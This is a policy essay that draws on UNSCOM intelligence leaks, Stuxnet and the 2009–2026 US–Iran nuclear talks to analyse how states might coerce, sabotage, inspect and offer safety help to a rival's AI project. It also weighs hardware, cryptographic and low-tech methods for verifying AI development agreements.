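Iraq had reason to worry that the inspectors' findings would reach American intelligence. Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999) reports that in January 1999 American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors. The officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections and denied using UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, to help overthrow Saddam.

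The next day, Lippman and Gellman (1999), citing American and UN officials, reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial equipment that captured the messages, which were then hand-delivered to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

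The commission's leaders knew about a radio operation of this kind, but Gellman later described separate American espionage that used the commission's remote cameras as cover. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarises the claim, based on unnamed officials and documents, that the commission neither knew about nor benefited from this espionage. A White House spokesman confirmed that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on what the commission knew.

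The American government admitted that the inspections had yielded intelligence. The account of the eavesdropping is detailed but relies largely on anonymous officials, and the purpose of the eavesdropping remains in dispute. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. FAIR, an American media watchdog, cites reports that the commission's data was used to help pick targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, the use that B would fear most.

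Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This seems too confident. The recordings show that Iraq's leaders feared exposure, but Pauly's evidence from the same regime shows that they also doubted that any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Safer inspections would have removed only the fear of exposure.

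The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel proposed in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees where possible, not experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. These changes would have made spying harder, though an intelligence agency can recruit a UN employee too.

### Iran's claims about its inspectors

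Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of similar conduct, though the public evidence is much weaker. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked, Iran announced that it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports Iranian claims that the documents proved "complete coordination" between the agency and Israel, and that Israel had received Iran's confidential communications with the agency. According to Fair Observer, Iran also claimed that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the locations of nuclear research and the names of scientists.

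The first published documents don't support charges this serious. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he chaired a group of nuclear exporters, and emails about a place on a discussion panel. It found no concrete evidence of collusion. This account first appeared in an Israeli newspaper, so Iran would hardly accept it as neutral, but the burden of proof is on Iran. In November 2026, Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* carried the same accusation from Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, and offered no new proof.

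The evidence is better for a leak in the other direction, from the IAEA to Iran. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied its confidential documents. If Iran could obtain them, other governments might be able to as well, without Grossi's help.

One of Iran's worries about inspections would remain even if nothing leaked. In UNN's *The head of Iran’s nuclear program accused the US and Israel*, Eslami says the two countries want the bombed sites inspected so that they can see what their strikes did. Whatever their motive, an honest report on which equipment had survived would help an attacker plan the next strike. B would have the same problem if it let inspectors into a damaged data centre.

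Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. As a result, the agency still doesn't know exactly where to find an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began. The same article reports an American reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. A state might worry about how such an offer could affect inspectors even if it doesn't think they are corrupt.

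### Checking AI work without seeing it

B would need something like the missile sensor, which checks one agreed fact and reveals nothing else. *Confidential Computing*, a security feature of some chips, could let A's tests run on B's model in a sealed environment, with the chip signing the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

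Friendly organisations can use such chips today, but rivals would try to break them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand such attacks, and cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws are also hard to repair. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this way of proving what a chip has run as needing research and development before governments could rely on it.

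Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, but a device from A could hide a tool for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, openly published designs, scan them for additions, and physically limit what the devices can transmit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a short fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. B could later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The gateway is still a schematic design, and someone would presumably have to visit the data centre to confirm that no cable bypasses it.

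Measuring electricity use is a cruder check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a developer that runs hidden work alongside its declared work, and points out that a power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. The developer also controls the chips' clocks and number formats, which affect how much computing it gets from the same electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, whereas a real agreement would have to cover thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to distort the readings.

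B could use cryptography to prove to A that a certain model produced certain test results without revealing where it keeps the model, because it could send the proof from anywhere. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a particular model and can then prove that an answer came from it. The scheme keeps the weights secret but reveals how the model's parts connect.

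B might also take its model to a small computing centre built for the purpose. In Baker and colleagues' version, A supplies and guards the machines, while B controls everything that leaves the building. Only the verdict needs to leave, and B wouldn't have to reveal where it trained the model.

Both methods show that B tested the model it presented, but not that B has no stronger, untested model elsewhere. To rule that out, A would have to account for B's chips, and most ways of doing so reveal where they are. B can therefore prove a good deal about its caution while hiding its data centres, but it can't easily prove that its evidence covers all its models.

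Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, low-technology methods are likely to be critical if states need verification soon. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a second project that a cryptographic proof would miss. But nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. After Iraq, B would also have to consider that an interviewer might be recruiting spies.

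## Sabotage during the Iran talks that led to the 2015 agreement

From 2009 to 2015 the United States negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme, and for part of that time it apparently sabotaged the programme. American negotiators also offered help with nuclear safety, first in 2009 and again in the final agreement. This is the closest well-documented precedent for pairing coercion against a rival's AI project with offers of safety cooperation, though Iran didn't know about the sabotage when it received the first offer.

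Iran negotiated with the United States, China, France, Russia, Britain and Germany. Most of the dispute was about uranium. At Natanz, Iran spun uranium gas in high-speed centrifuges to *enrich* it, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most of Iran's enriched uranium was at about 3.5%. A research reactor in Tehran needed just under 20%, and a weapon needs about 90%.

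### Two timelines

| Period | Negotiations | Covert campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Six powers propose that Iran stop expanding enrichment in return for no new UN sanctions | First small cyberattacks on Natanz |
| 2009 | United States joins the talks fully in April; negotiators draft a fuel swap in October; secret channel opens in Oman | Stuxnet worm released in June; unusual centrifuge losses begin late in the year |
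| 2010 | Iran starts enriching to 20% in February; new UN sanctions in June | Stuxnet becomes public in the summer; killings of scientists begin |
| 2011 | Istanbul talks fail in January | Killings continue |
| 2012 | Rounds in Istanbul, Baghdad and Moscow from April to June | Killings continue; researchers discover Flame, a spying program |
| 2013–2015 | Hassan Rouhani wins Iran's election in June 2013; interim deal on 24 November 2013; final agreement on 14 July 2015 | By March 2014, reports of American pressure on Israel to stop the killings |

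The dates of the formal talks are well established, and the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* lists them. The Oman channel was secret at the time. Gulf News' *Timeline traces rise of crisis, collapse of deal, war and fragile ceasefire* dates the channel's opening to October 2009 and records another step between the two governments in July 2012, almost a year before Rouhani's election.

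Evidence about the covert campaign is weaker. The main account of Stuxnet, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), is based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would be named. They said that the United States and Israel had built the worm, that President Bush had authorised the programme and that President Obama had accelerated it. A separate Washington Post report, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012), also attributed the worm to the two countries. At that point the American government had never admitted using a cyberweapon, and the researchers who analysed the code couldn't tell who had written it. Aanonsen (2025) warns in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the surviving record is opaque and selective. The attribution is probably right, but officials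 who ran an operation have reasons to exaggerate what it achieved.

Sanger's sources may also have misremembered when the worm did its damage. They said that a version sent in soon after the worm became public in 2010 disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put the loss of about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet only a possible cause. If both accounts describe the same loss, the earlier date is more likely, because IAEA cameras at the plant recorded the machines being taken out. The earlier date also fits World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*, which dates the worm's release to June 2009.

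At least five Iranian nuclear scientists died, most of them from bombs planted on their cars. CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists* attributes the killings to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, though Israel has never acknowledged them. The Flame malware is the least certain case, because it copied information from Iranian officials' computers, which is espionage rather than sabotage, and because American officials declined to tell Sanger whether their government was behind it.

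### The safety offer of 2009

In June 2009, the month of Stuxnet's reported release, Iran asked the IAEA to help it find new fuel for the Tehran reactor, which made medical isotopes. The Belfer Center's *The Deal That Got Away*, co-written by the head of the American delegation, Daniel Poneman, describes the offer made in response. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kg of its 3.5% enriched uranium, about three quarters of its stock, and receive about 120 kg of reactor fuel, enough for 10 to 15 years. Iran could keep making isotopes for its patients, and most of the uranium it could have enriched further for a bomb would leave the country.

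Iran didn't trust France, which was to make the fuel. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had bought a tenth of a French-led enrichment company, but the Islamic Republic never received any fuel from it. The negotiators therefore added guarantees. The IAEA would take custody of the uranium. Russia would sign the contract and hire the French itself. Finally, the United States offered a statement of political support and help with making the old reactor safer.

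Washington was unwilling to guarantee the fuel directly, so it proposed sending the safety help through the IAEA. Poneman thought Iran wanted the prestige of some relationship with the United States, and the safety upgrade was a way to offer a little of it. If he was right, the help was worth more to Iran than the engineering alone. A rival's AI developers might likewise value American safety advice partly as a sign that the United States saw them as equals.

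Iran's negotiators accepted a draft on 21 October, but their government never confirmed it. President Ahmadinejad, who had just won a disputed election, wanted the deal, but many of his rivals opposed it to deny him a success. Rouhani later criticised it too, comparing it to a long suspension of enrichment. A few weeks after the talks, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, accused American officials of smiling while hiding daggers behind their backs.

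If Sanger's account is right, Khamenei had more reason to be suspicious than he knew. But the sabotage is unlikely to explain the refusal, because Iran's engineers had apparently not yet discovered it. The attackers had intended them to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. The sabotage could damage trust only later, once Iran's leaders learned that the government offering to make one reactor safer had been wrecking equipment at Natanz.

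The sabotage also did not preserve the offer. In May 2010, Brazil and Turkey joined Iran in proposing a similar swap, again for 1,200 kg. The United States, France and Russia rejected it, partly because Iran's stock had grown and Iran had begun enriching to 20%. Both changes came during or just after the months when centrifuges were failing in unusual numbers.

### How long a delay Stuxnet caused

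Sanger reported an internal American estimate that the cyberattacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but noted that some experts inside and outside the government doubted it. His January 2016 New York Times article *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, written after Iran had carried out its first obligations under the agreement, puts the delay lower, at "only a year or so".

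Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Measured by working machines, Iran recovered quickly. Warrick reports in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that inspectors' cameras showed Iran removing more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges over six months, and that hundreds of new ones then arrived. Some of the removed machines would have broken anyway. Albright and Stricker estimate in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that about 10% ordinarily failed each year, which for 9,000 machines means about 450 failures in six months. If the removed machines include these ordinary failures, sabotage may explain only about half of the removals. Poor manufacturing and a shortage of good parts could explain some of the rest.

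Stuxnet had even less effect on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In an analysis quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded in February 2011 that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, the stock grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The article also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet at best slowed the rate of enrichment temporarily.

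The attack did more harm to Iran's capacity to build more centrifuges. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that output had risen to about 150 kg a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it. Iran depended on smuggled materials, and Albright and Stricker's institute estimated that it could build between 12,000 and 15,000 IR-1s in all. It already had about 9,000 in place and 2,000 broken, which left enough material for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Without the loss of 1,000 machines, it would have had enough for 2,000 to 5,000, so the loss used up between a fifth and a half of its spare capacity.

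Barzashka is more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She considers the evidence of Stuxnet's effect circumstantial and inconclusive, and thinks the 2009 version was badly timed and may even have helped Iran on balance. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger responded to similar doubts from other experts by saying that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges if it hadn't been busy looking for faults and firing people.

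That point is fair, but it can't support a figure as precise as 18 months. The estimate came from the government that ordered the attack, and outsiders can't check it. The inspectors' measurements are more reliable, and they fit a delay in expanding the plant much better than a delay in accumulating uranium.

### Whether the attacks stopped

The cyberattacks continued after the worm became public. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down, then decided to continue it. In June 2012, the month of the Moscow round of talks, Sanger reported that parts of the programme were still running. There is little public evidence about what happened to it after that.

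There is better evidence that the United States pressed Israel to stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists. As secretary of state, Hillary Clinton had publicly condemned the killings without naming Israel. In March 2014, Dan Raviv of CBS News wrote that sources close to Israel's intelligence agencies had felt "more than a hint" of pressure from the Obama administration to stop them. According to his sources, Prime Minister Netanyahu then ordered Mossad to look for evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim deal.

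Raviv also attributes the change to Mossad's fear that Iran would capture and hang its best agents, so we can't tell from his account how much the American request mattered. The account also rests on unnamed sources he consulted while updating a book about Israeli intelligence. Still, it suggests that a state can ask an ally for restraint and get at least some. It also suggests that spies can be useful after attacks end, since an agency that has penetrated a project can help check that a rival is keeping a deal.

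The United States was also trying to prevent an open Israeli attack. Israel was a potential *spoiler*, a third party whose attacks can wreck a negotiation. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) argues that Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, created a war scare in 2011 and 2012 to bargain for a firmer American commitment to use force if necessary. But Barak later said they had really planned to attack, and The New York Times, citing his memoirs, reports that Netanyahu nearly gave the order three times.

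Several officials told Sanger that the United States had involved Israel closely in Stuxnet partly to convince the Israelis that bombing Iran was unnecessary. If that worked, the sabotage protected the talks by reassuring Israel, regardless of how much it damaged Iran's centrifuges.

In the interim deal, Iran received limited sanctions relief, access to some frozen money and a promise of no new nuclear-related sanctions. The Arms Control Association's summary of the terms includes nothing about sabotage. It is not known whether Iran also received a private promise that the attacks would stop.

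### The help in the 2015 agreement

The final agreement mainly exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear work for an end to sanctions, but its *Annex III* covered civil nuclear cooperation. In it, the six powers and the European Union said they were prepared to help Iran establish a Nuclear Safety Centre, which would train reactor operators and regulators and teach lessons from experience elsewhere. They also offered safety software, visits to foreign power plants, help in preparing for severe accidents, and advice on keeping a regulator independent. If Iran asked, they would jointly review its existing reactors.

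In another clause, the United States and other parties offered training to improve Iran's ability to protect its nuclear facilities against threats "including sabotage". This shows that rivals can sometimes agree even on security advice. The United States probably gave up little by making the offer, because courses, workshops and best practices would do more against terrorists or thieves than against a foreign intelligence agency with years of access. The offer also came after a deal that gave the United States less reason to attack.

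Some of the offers were much firmer than others. The annex set up an international partnership to redesign the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and required a signed document defining each party's responsibilities before the agreement took effect. Russia would help Iran convert some centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant to make stable isotopes. These projects reduced the risk of a bomb, so the powers had their own reasons to finish them. The safety centre, by contrast, had no budget, no opening date and no country in charge, and the text repeatedly limits the help to what is "appropriate".

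The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, adopted in July 2015, encouraged other states to join the cooperation but didn't commit them to any particular project. The annex lists the safety centre and training that Iran was promised, but it doesn't show whether the centre opened or the training took place. Iran's commitments were much easier to check. By January 2016 it had dismantled much of its equipment and shipped out 98% of its nuclear fuel. Cooperation lost much of its basis after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

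### Why Iran agreed

Many of Obama's aides believed that sabotage had played a critical part in persuading Iran, according to The New York Times. On this view, Stuxnet and the faulty equipment that American agents had slipped into Iran's supplies broke machines and also convinced Iran's leaders that their enemies had deeply infiltrated the programme and could see what it was doing.

The timing only weakly supports this. Iran's known centrifuge losses peaked more than three years before the interim deal. In between, Iran raised its enrichment level, filled Fordow with about 2,800 centrifuges and accumulated much more uranium. Sabotage could not have worked as coercion before the worm became public. A growing fear of infiltration might still have affected Iran's leaders later, but the public evidence for this is mostly the opinion of American officials.

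The case that sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement is stronger than the case that sabotage did. The United States targeted banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's oil shipments fell by more than half. The 2013 interim deal and the 2015 agreement both gave Iran relief from sanctions, which suggests that it wanted relief badly. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister who negotiated for Iran, argued that sanctions had been counterproductive, since the number of centrifuges grew as sanctions tightened. That is a good objection to the claim that sanctions slowed the programme, but it does less to show that Iran didn't want them lifted.

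The powers had also changed their terms. At Istanbul in January 2011, Iran asked them to recognise a right to enrich and to lift sanctions before it would discuss a new swap, and they refused both. The interim deal in 2013 let Iran continue enriching at low levels and eased some sanctions. In the earlier condition for compliance, *S* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *C*), allowing some enrichment raises *C*, what Iran keeps if it complies. Suppose the finished project is worth 100 to the target, compliance leaves it with 20, and sabotage succeeds half the time. The offer then has to be worth more than 40. If the target may keep a limited programme, so that compliance leaves it with 60, the offer only has to be worth more than 20. To get the same reduction from sabotage alone, the attacker would have to raise its success rate from 50% to 75%.

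Rouhani's election probably explains why the deal came when it did. He called for serious negotiations three days after his inauguration in August 2013, and the interim deal followed less than four months later. In 2009, by contrast, domestic rivalry had helped destroy an agreement. But the election doesn't explain everything, because Khamenei held ultimate power throughout and the secret channel in Oman opened before Rouhani took office.

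Sanctions, better terms and a new government all made Iranian concessions more likely, and their effects can't be neatly separated. Sabotage may also have contributed, but it is hard to find a concession that can't be explained without it.

### Buying time or hardening Iran

Albright and Stricker argued in January 2011 that Iran's setbacks would give diplomacy more time and make a military strike less urgent. Obama seems to have agreed, telling aides that if the cyberattacks failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might attack. Scholars such as Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Aanonsen reviews, say cyber operations may release pressure by letting a government act without going to war. Lennart Maschmeyer, also in her review, however, thinks such operations are usually too slow, weak or unreliable to be of much use, and expects states to use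 them mostly on their own, not alongside diplomacy.

The claim that sabotage gained time is most convincing when applied to Israel's decision about whether to bomb Iran. Iran's uranium stock kept growing, so by that measure the attacks caused little delay, but they may have done more to delay an Israeli strike.

Barzashka, by contrast, argues that Stuxnet strengthened Iran's programme. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found, and so encouraged it to improve its security. Iran also announced a military cyber unit. Aanonsen writes that Iran had used data-destroying malware of its own within two years of understanding the extent of the sabotage.

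Some of Iran's hardening had other causes, though. American, British and French leaders revealed the underground plant at Fordow in September 2009, and Iran began enriching to 20% in February 2010, before the worm became public. Sabotage may have made a deal harder to reach, but a more suspicious and better-defended Iran still made one in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

A target of sabotage may slow down rather than hurry. When a few centrifuges failed at Natanz, Iran's engineers shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for the fault. An AI developer that mistook sabotage for a software bug might also stop to investigate, which would slow it down and perhaps improve its testing. The developer comes under pressure to rush once it realises that it is being attacked, and a state that pairs its attacks with an offer has to reveal them.

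The sanctions on Iran were conditional. Iran knew who had imposed them, what it had to do and roughly what relief it would get. The sabotage was deniable, which may have made the talks easier, since Iran's leaders could negotiate without openly forgiving an attack and American leaders didn't have to defend one. But deniability also meant that Iran couldn't stop the attacks by complying. If a rival's AI project faced the same combination of conditional sanctions and deniable sabotage, careful developers would be as exposed to sabotage as careless ones.

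Iran could replace 1,000 centrifuges in months, but each replacement drew on a limited supply of parts. A state that can't easily buy advanced chips would be in a fairly similar position after losing a data centre. It might recover its output but lose much of its capacity to expand.

Inspection is harder to reproduce for AI. IAEA cameras let outsiders count the centrifuges that Iran removed and replaced, and both deals limited measurable quantities, such as kilograms of uranium. Inspectors could confirm in January 2014 that Iran had stopped enriching to 20%. No comparable inspection body counts an AI developer's chips or checks how long it has tested a model. The cameras also had a drawback for Iran, because the images from Natanz showed the results of the sabotage.

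Iran was also not racing the United States to build the first bomb. Iran lost time and money to a year's delay, but the delay didn't let the attacker gain something that only one of them could have. A Chinese or American AI project that lost a year to its main competitor might consider the loss much more serious, and a safety centre with no opening date would do little to make up for it.

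## Attacks during the Iran talks of 2021 to 2026

Iran reached the 2015 agreement after years of sabotage that no government had officially admitted. Since the United States left that agreement in 2018, attackers have struck Iran three times during talks with Washington, each time on a larger scale. The United States denied any part in the first attack, joined the second after it had begun, and launched the third with Israel.

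| | April 2021 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Israel, according to Iran and most outside reports | Israel, then also the United States | The United States and Israel together |
| Who was negotiating | Iran and the United States, through intermediaries in Vienna | Iran and the United States, with Oman mediating | Iran and the United States |
| What was on offer | Sanctions relief for a return to the 2015 limits | Sanctions relief and normal relations for giving up enrichment | A nuclear agreement on terms still in dispute |
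| What Iran did next | Raised enrichment to 60% and kept negotiating | Suspended talks with the United States for about eight months | Agreed to a ceasefire within six weeks and signed a memorandum in June |

### The Natanz blackout

In early April 2021, Iran and the United States began talks about returning to the 2015 agreement. The Iranians wouldn't meet the Americans, so other governments carried messages between them. In *The Natanz Blackout*, Takeyh describes two working groups, one identifying sanctions for the United States to lift and the other identifying changes for Iran to make to its programme. The two sides mainly disagreed about who should move first.

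On 11 April, days after the talks opened, an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel, which did not confirm involvement. Finnegan (2021) reports in *US, Iran recommit to indirect talks after sabotage attack on nuclear site* that the White House said the United States was "not involved in any manner". The American defence secretary was in Israel that day, which made the denial harder to believe. Kirsten Fontenrose, a former American security official quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Did the Iran nuclear talks just blow up?*, thought the secretary might have learned of the operation only as it happened, and that the attackers may have meant it as a signal to Washington as much as to Tehran.

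Iran retaliated but kept negotiating. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack*, Iran raised enrichment to 60%, three times its previous high, while the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, overruled hard-liners who wanted the negotiators to come home. By the following week, the talks had reportedly reached the drafting stage. President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would stop enriching to 60% and 20% if the other parties returned to full compliance.

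Iran made only grams of uranium enriched to 60% at first, and it could stop, so its retaliation was also a bargaining chip. A state whose AI project came under attack might try something similar by suspending its safety tests and offering to resume them once the attacks ended. But an untested model could cause an accident before the two sides settle, whereas enriched uranium can be stored until they do.

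The blackout damaged the American offer more than it damaged the timetable. Barbara Slavin, also quoted by the Atlantic Council, said American negotiators would have to explain what they had known in advance and what, if anything, they could do to prevent more attacks after Iran returned to compliance. The United States denied any part in the attack, but it still needed to give an assurance that covered such attacks.

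The attack also affected Iranian politics. Slavin's colleague Holly Dagres pointed out that after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to speed up the nuclear programme. Each attack gave opponents of the 2015 agreement another argument against the government that had signed it.

The Vienna talks eventually stalled without restoring the agreement. Takeyh had predicted that the attack would not derail them, since Iran had made the 2015 agreement after earlier sabotage. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association (2021) said the attack had damaged the American plan to return to compliance. Both could be right, since the negotiators kept working but Iran had more reason to insist on quick sanctions relief, when the dispute over who should move first was already difficult.

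### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Khamenei proposing new negotiations with a 60-day deadline. The Emirati political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdullah said Trump used the letter to demand that Iran dismantle its nuclear programme, stop all enrichment and end its support for allied armed groups. In return, the United States would lift sanctions and normalise relations. If Iran refused to negotiate, it would face military strikes.

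The two governments began talks in Oman on 12 April. Iran reportedly offered to temporarily lower its enrichment to 3.67% in return for access to frozen funds and permission to sell oil. In later steps, it would permanently end high-level enrichment and restore inspections in exchange for more sanctions relief. Iran also proposed to build at least 19 more reactors and suggested that American companies could take part. This proposal, made by the target of the coercion, is the closest that the bargaining in any of the three episodes came to civil nuclear cooperation.

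On 27 May, Trump said an agreement with strong inspections was close. On 13 June, with a sixth round of talks scheduled, Israel attacked Iran's military leaders and nuclear scientists. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended the negotiations indefinitely.

Iran could have drawn two lessons from the strikes. They began 62 days after the first round of talks, so Iran could conclude that the United States would enforce its deadlines, which would make the next threat more credible. But the next meeting was already arranged, so Iran could also conclude that negotiating offered no protection from attack. A coercer that wants both its threats and its promises believed has to worry about the second lesson. Pauly's assurance dilemma describes this trade-off, though here Iran's evidence came from an actual attack rather than a display of strength.

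The strikes also left the United States and its partners much less able to monitor the programme. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that after talks in June 2026, Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it would deal with them only under existing safeguards and its own laws. Three months later, The Korea Times' *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited a regional official who still listed the entry of inspectors among the concessions Washington wanted.

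So the United States had to bargain for access that inspectors already had, in part, before the attack. Similarly, if B let A's experts observe some of its AI testing and A then bombed the data centre, A would probably lose that access and have to offer more to get it back.

### The attack of February 2026 and the Islamabad memorandum

Iran and the United States resumed talks on 6 February 2026. By then Iran's security forces had violently suppressed large protests, and the United States had begun its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. On 28 February, after three weeks of talks, the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack than the one in 2025. The attacks killed Khamenei and Ali Larijani, who had joined the negotiations that month.

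If a state kills a rival's leaders, its assurances also have to cover their successors. In the invented case, A promises to leave B's data centre alone if B tests its models properly. If A had also killed B's head of government, that promise would no longer be enough, because B's new leaders would want to know whether they too were safe.

Iran responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed. The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April, but talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

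On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which Pakistan had mediated. The text is in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). NPR got its copy from an anonymous source, but the White House also sent a text to Congress, as Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) reports. The main terms were as follows:

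- Both states, "and their allies in the current war", would end military operations everywhere, including in Lebanon, and would not threaten or use force against each other.
- Iran would arrange safe passage for commercial ships, free of charge for 60 days, while the United States removed its blockade within 30 days.
- The United States would allow Iranian oil exports immediately, make frozen funds available, and help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.
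- Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was and agree on a way to dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision.
- The two sides would negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, and the UN Security Council would endorse it.

Some of this resembles conditional pressure. While the blockade was being lifted, the number of ships using Iranian ports was to rise in proportion to the shipping Iran restored in the strait. An official quoted in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) said the agreement "gives us a dial", presumably for adjusting relief to Iran's conduct. Both governments could count ships, which should be much easier than judging whether an AI developer has tested a model properly.

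The agreement still broke down within about three weeks. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), a Reuters explainer, shows that the two sides disagreed about what they had signed. Iran took the clause on safe passage as recognition of its right to manage the strait, and fired on ships that used a route it had not approved. The United States thought Iran had only promised not to obstruct shipping. On 7 July it withdrew the licence for Iranian oil sales, which Iran called a breach. Trump declared the agreement "over" the next day.

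The United States and Iran also disagreed over $6 billion of Iran's frozen funds held by Qatar, which said on 30 June that it had not transferred them. Vance had said the United States and Qatar would control the money and that it could be spent on American corn, soy and wheat, while Iran insisted on deciding for itself. Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister later announced that his country had stopped carrying out its commitments.

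Counting ships could not resolve a dispute over who controlled their route, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way. If A and B agreed that B would finish "a full programme of testing" before training a stronger model, they could count the tests and still disagree about who decides when the programme is complete.

### The spoiler problem

Lebanon was another source of dispute. It was harder for Washington to settle because Israel, which had already been a potential spoiler in the talks before 2015, was fighting there. An offer is worth less to the target when the spoiler is an ally of the state making it, because the target wants the attacks to stop whoever carries them out.

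After such an attack, the target may suspect that the state making the offer either approved of the attack or couldn't prevent it. A denial weakens the first suspicion but strengthens the second. If Iran's leaders believed the White House's denial in April 2021, they had less reason to think that American negotiators were lying, but more reason to doubt that an American promise would protect Natanz.

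The earlier condition for compliance shows how much this can matter. B complies if

*qS* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *C*) + (1 − *q*)*K*,

where *q* now stands for the chance that nobody attacks B after it complies. Suppose the finished project is worth 100 (*V*), B keeps 20 if it complies (*C*), sabotage succeeds half the time (*p*), and an attack after compliance costs B a further 20 (*K*). If B is 90% sure that A will keep its word and A has no dangerous allies, the help (*S*) has to be worth about 47. Now suppose A has an ally that will attack half the time, whatever A does. B's chance of being left alone falls to 45%, and the help has to be worth about 113. That is more than the finished project.

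This assumes that an attack deprives B of the help. If A has already handed over its research, an attack can't take the knowledge away, and the required value is only 51. Knowledge may therefore survive a spoiler better than frozen funds or an oil licence would.

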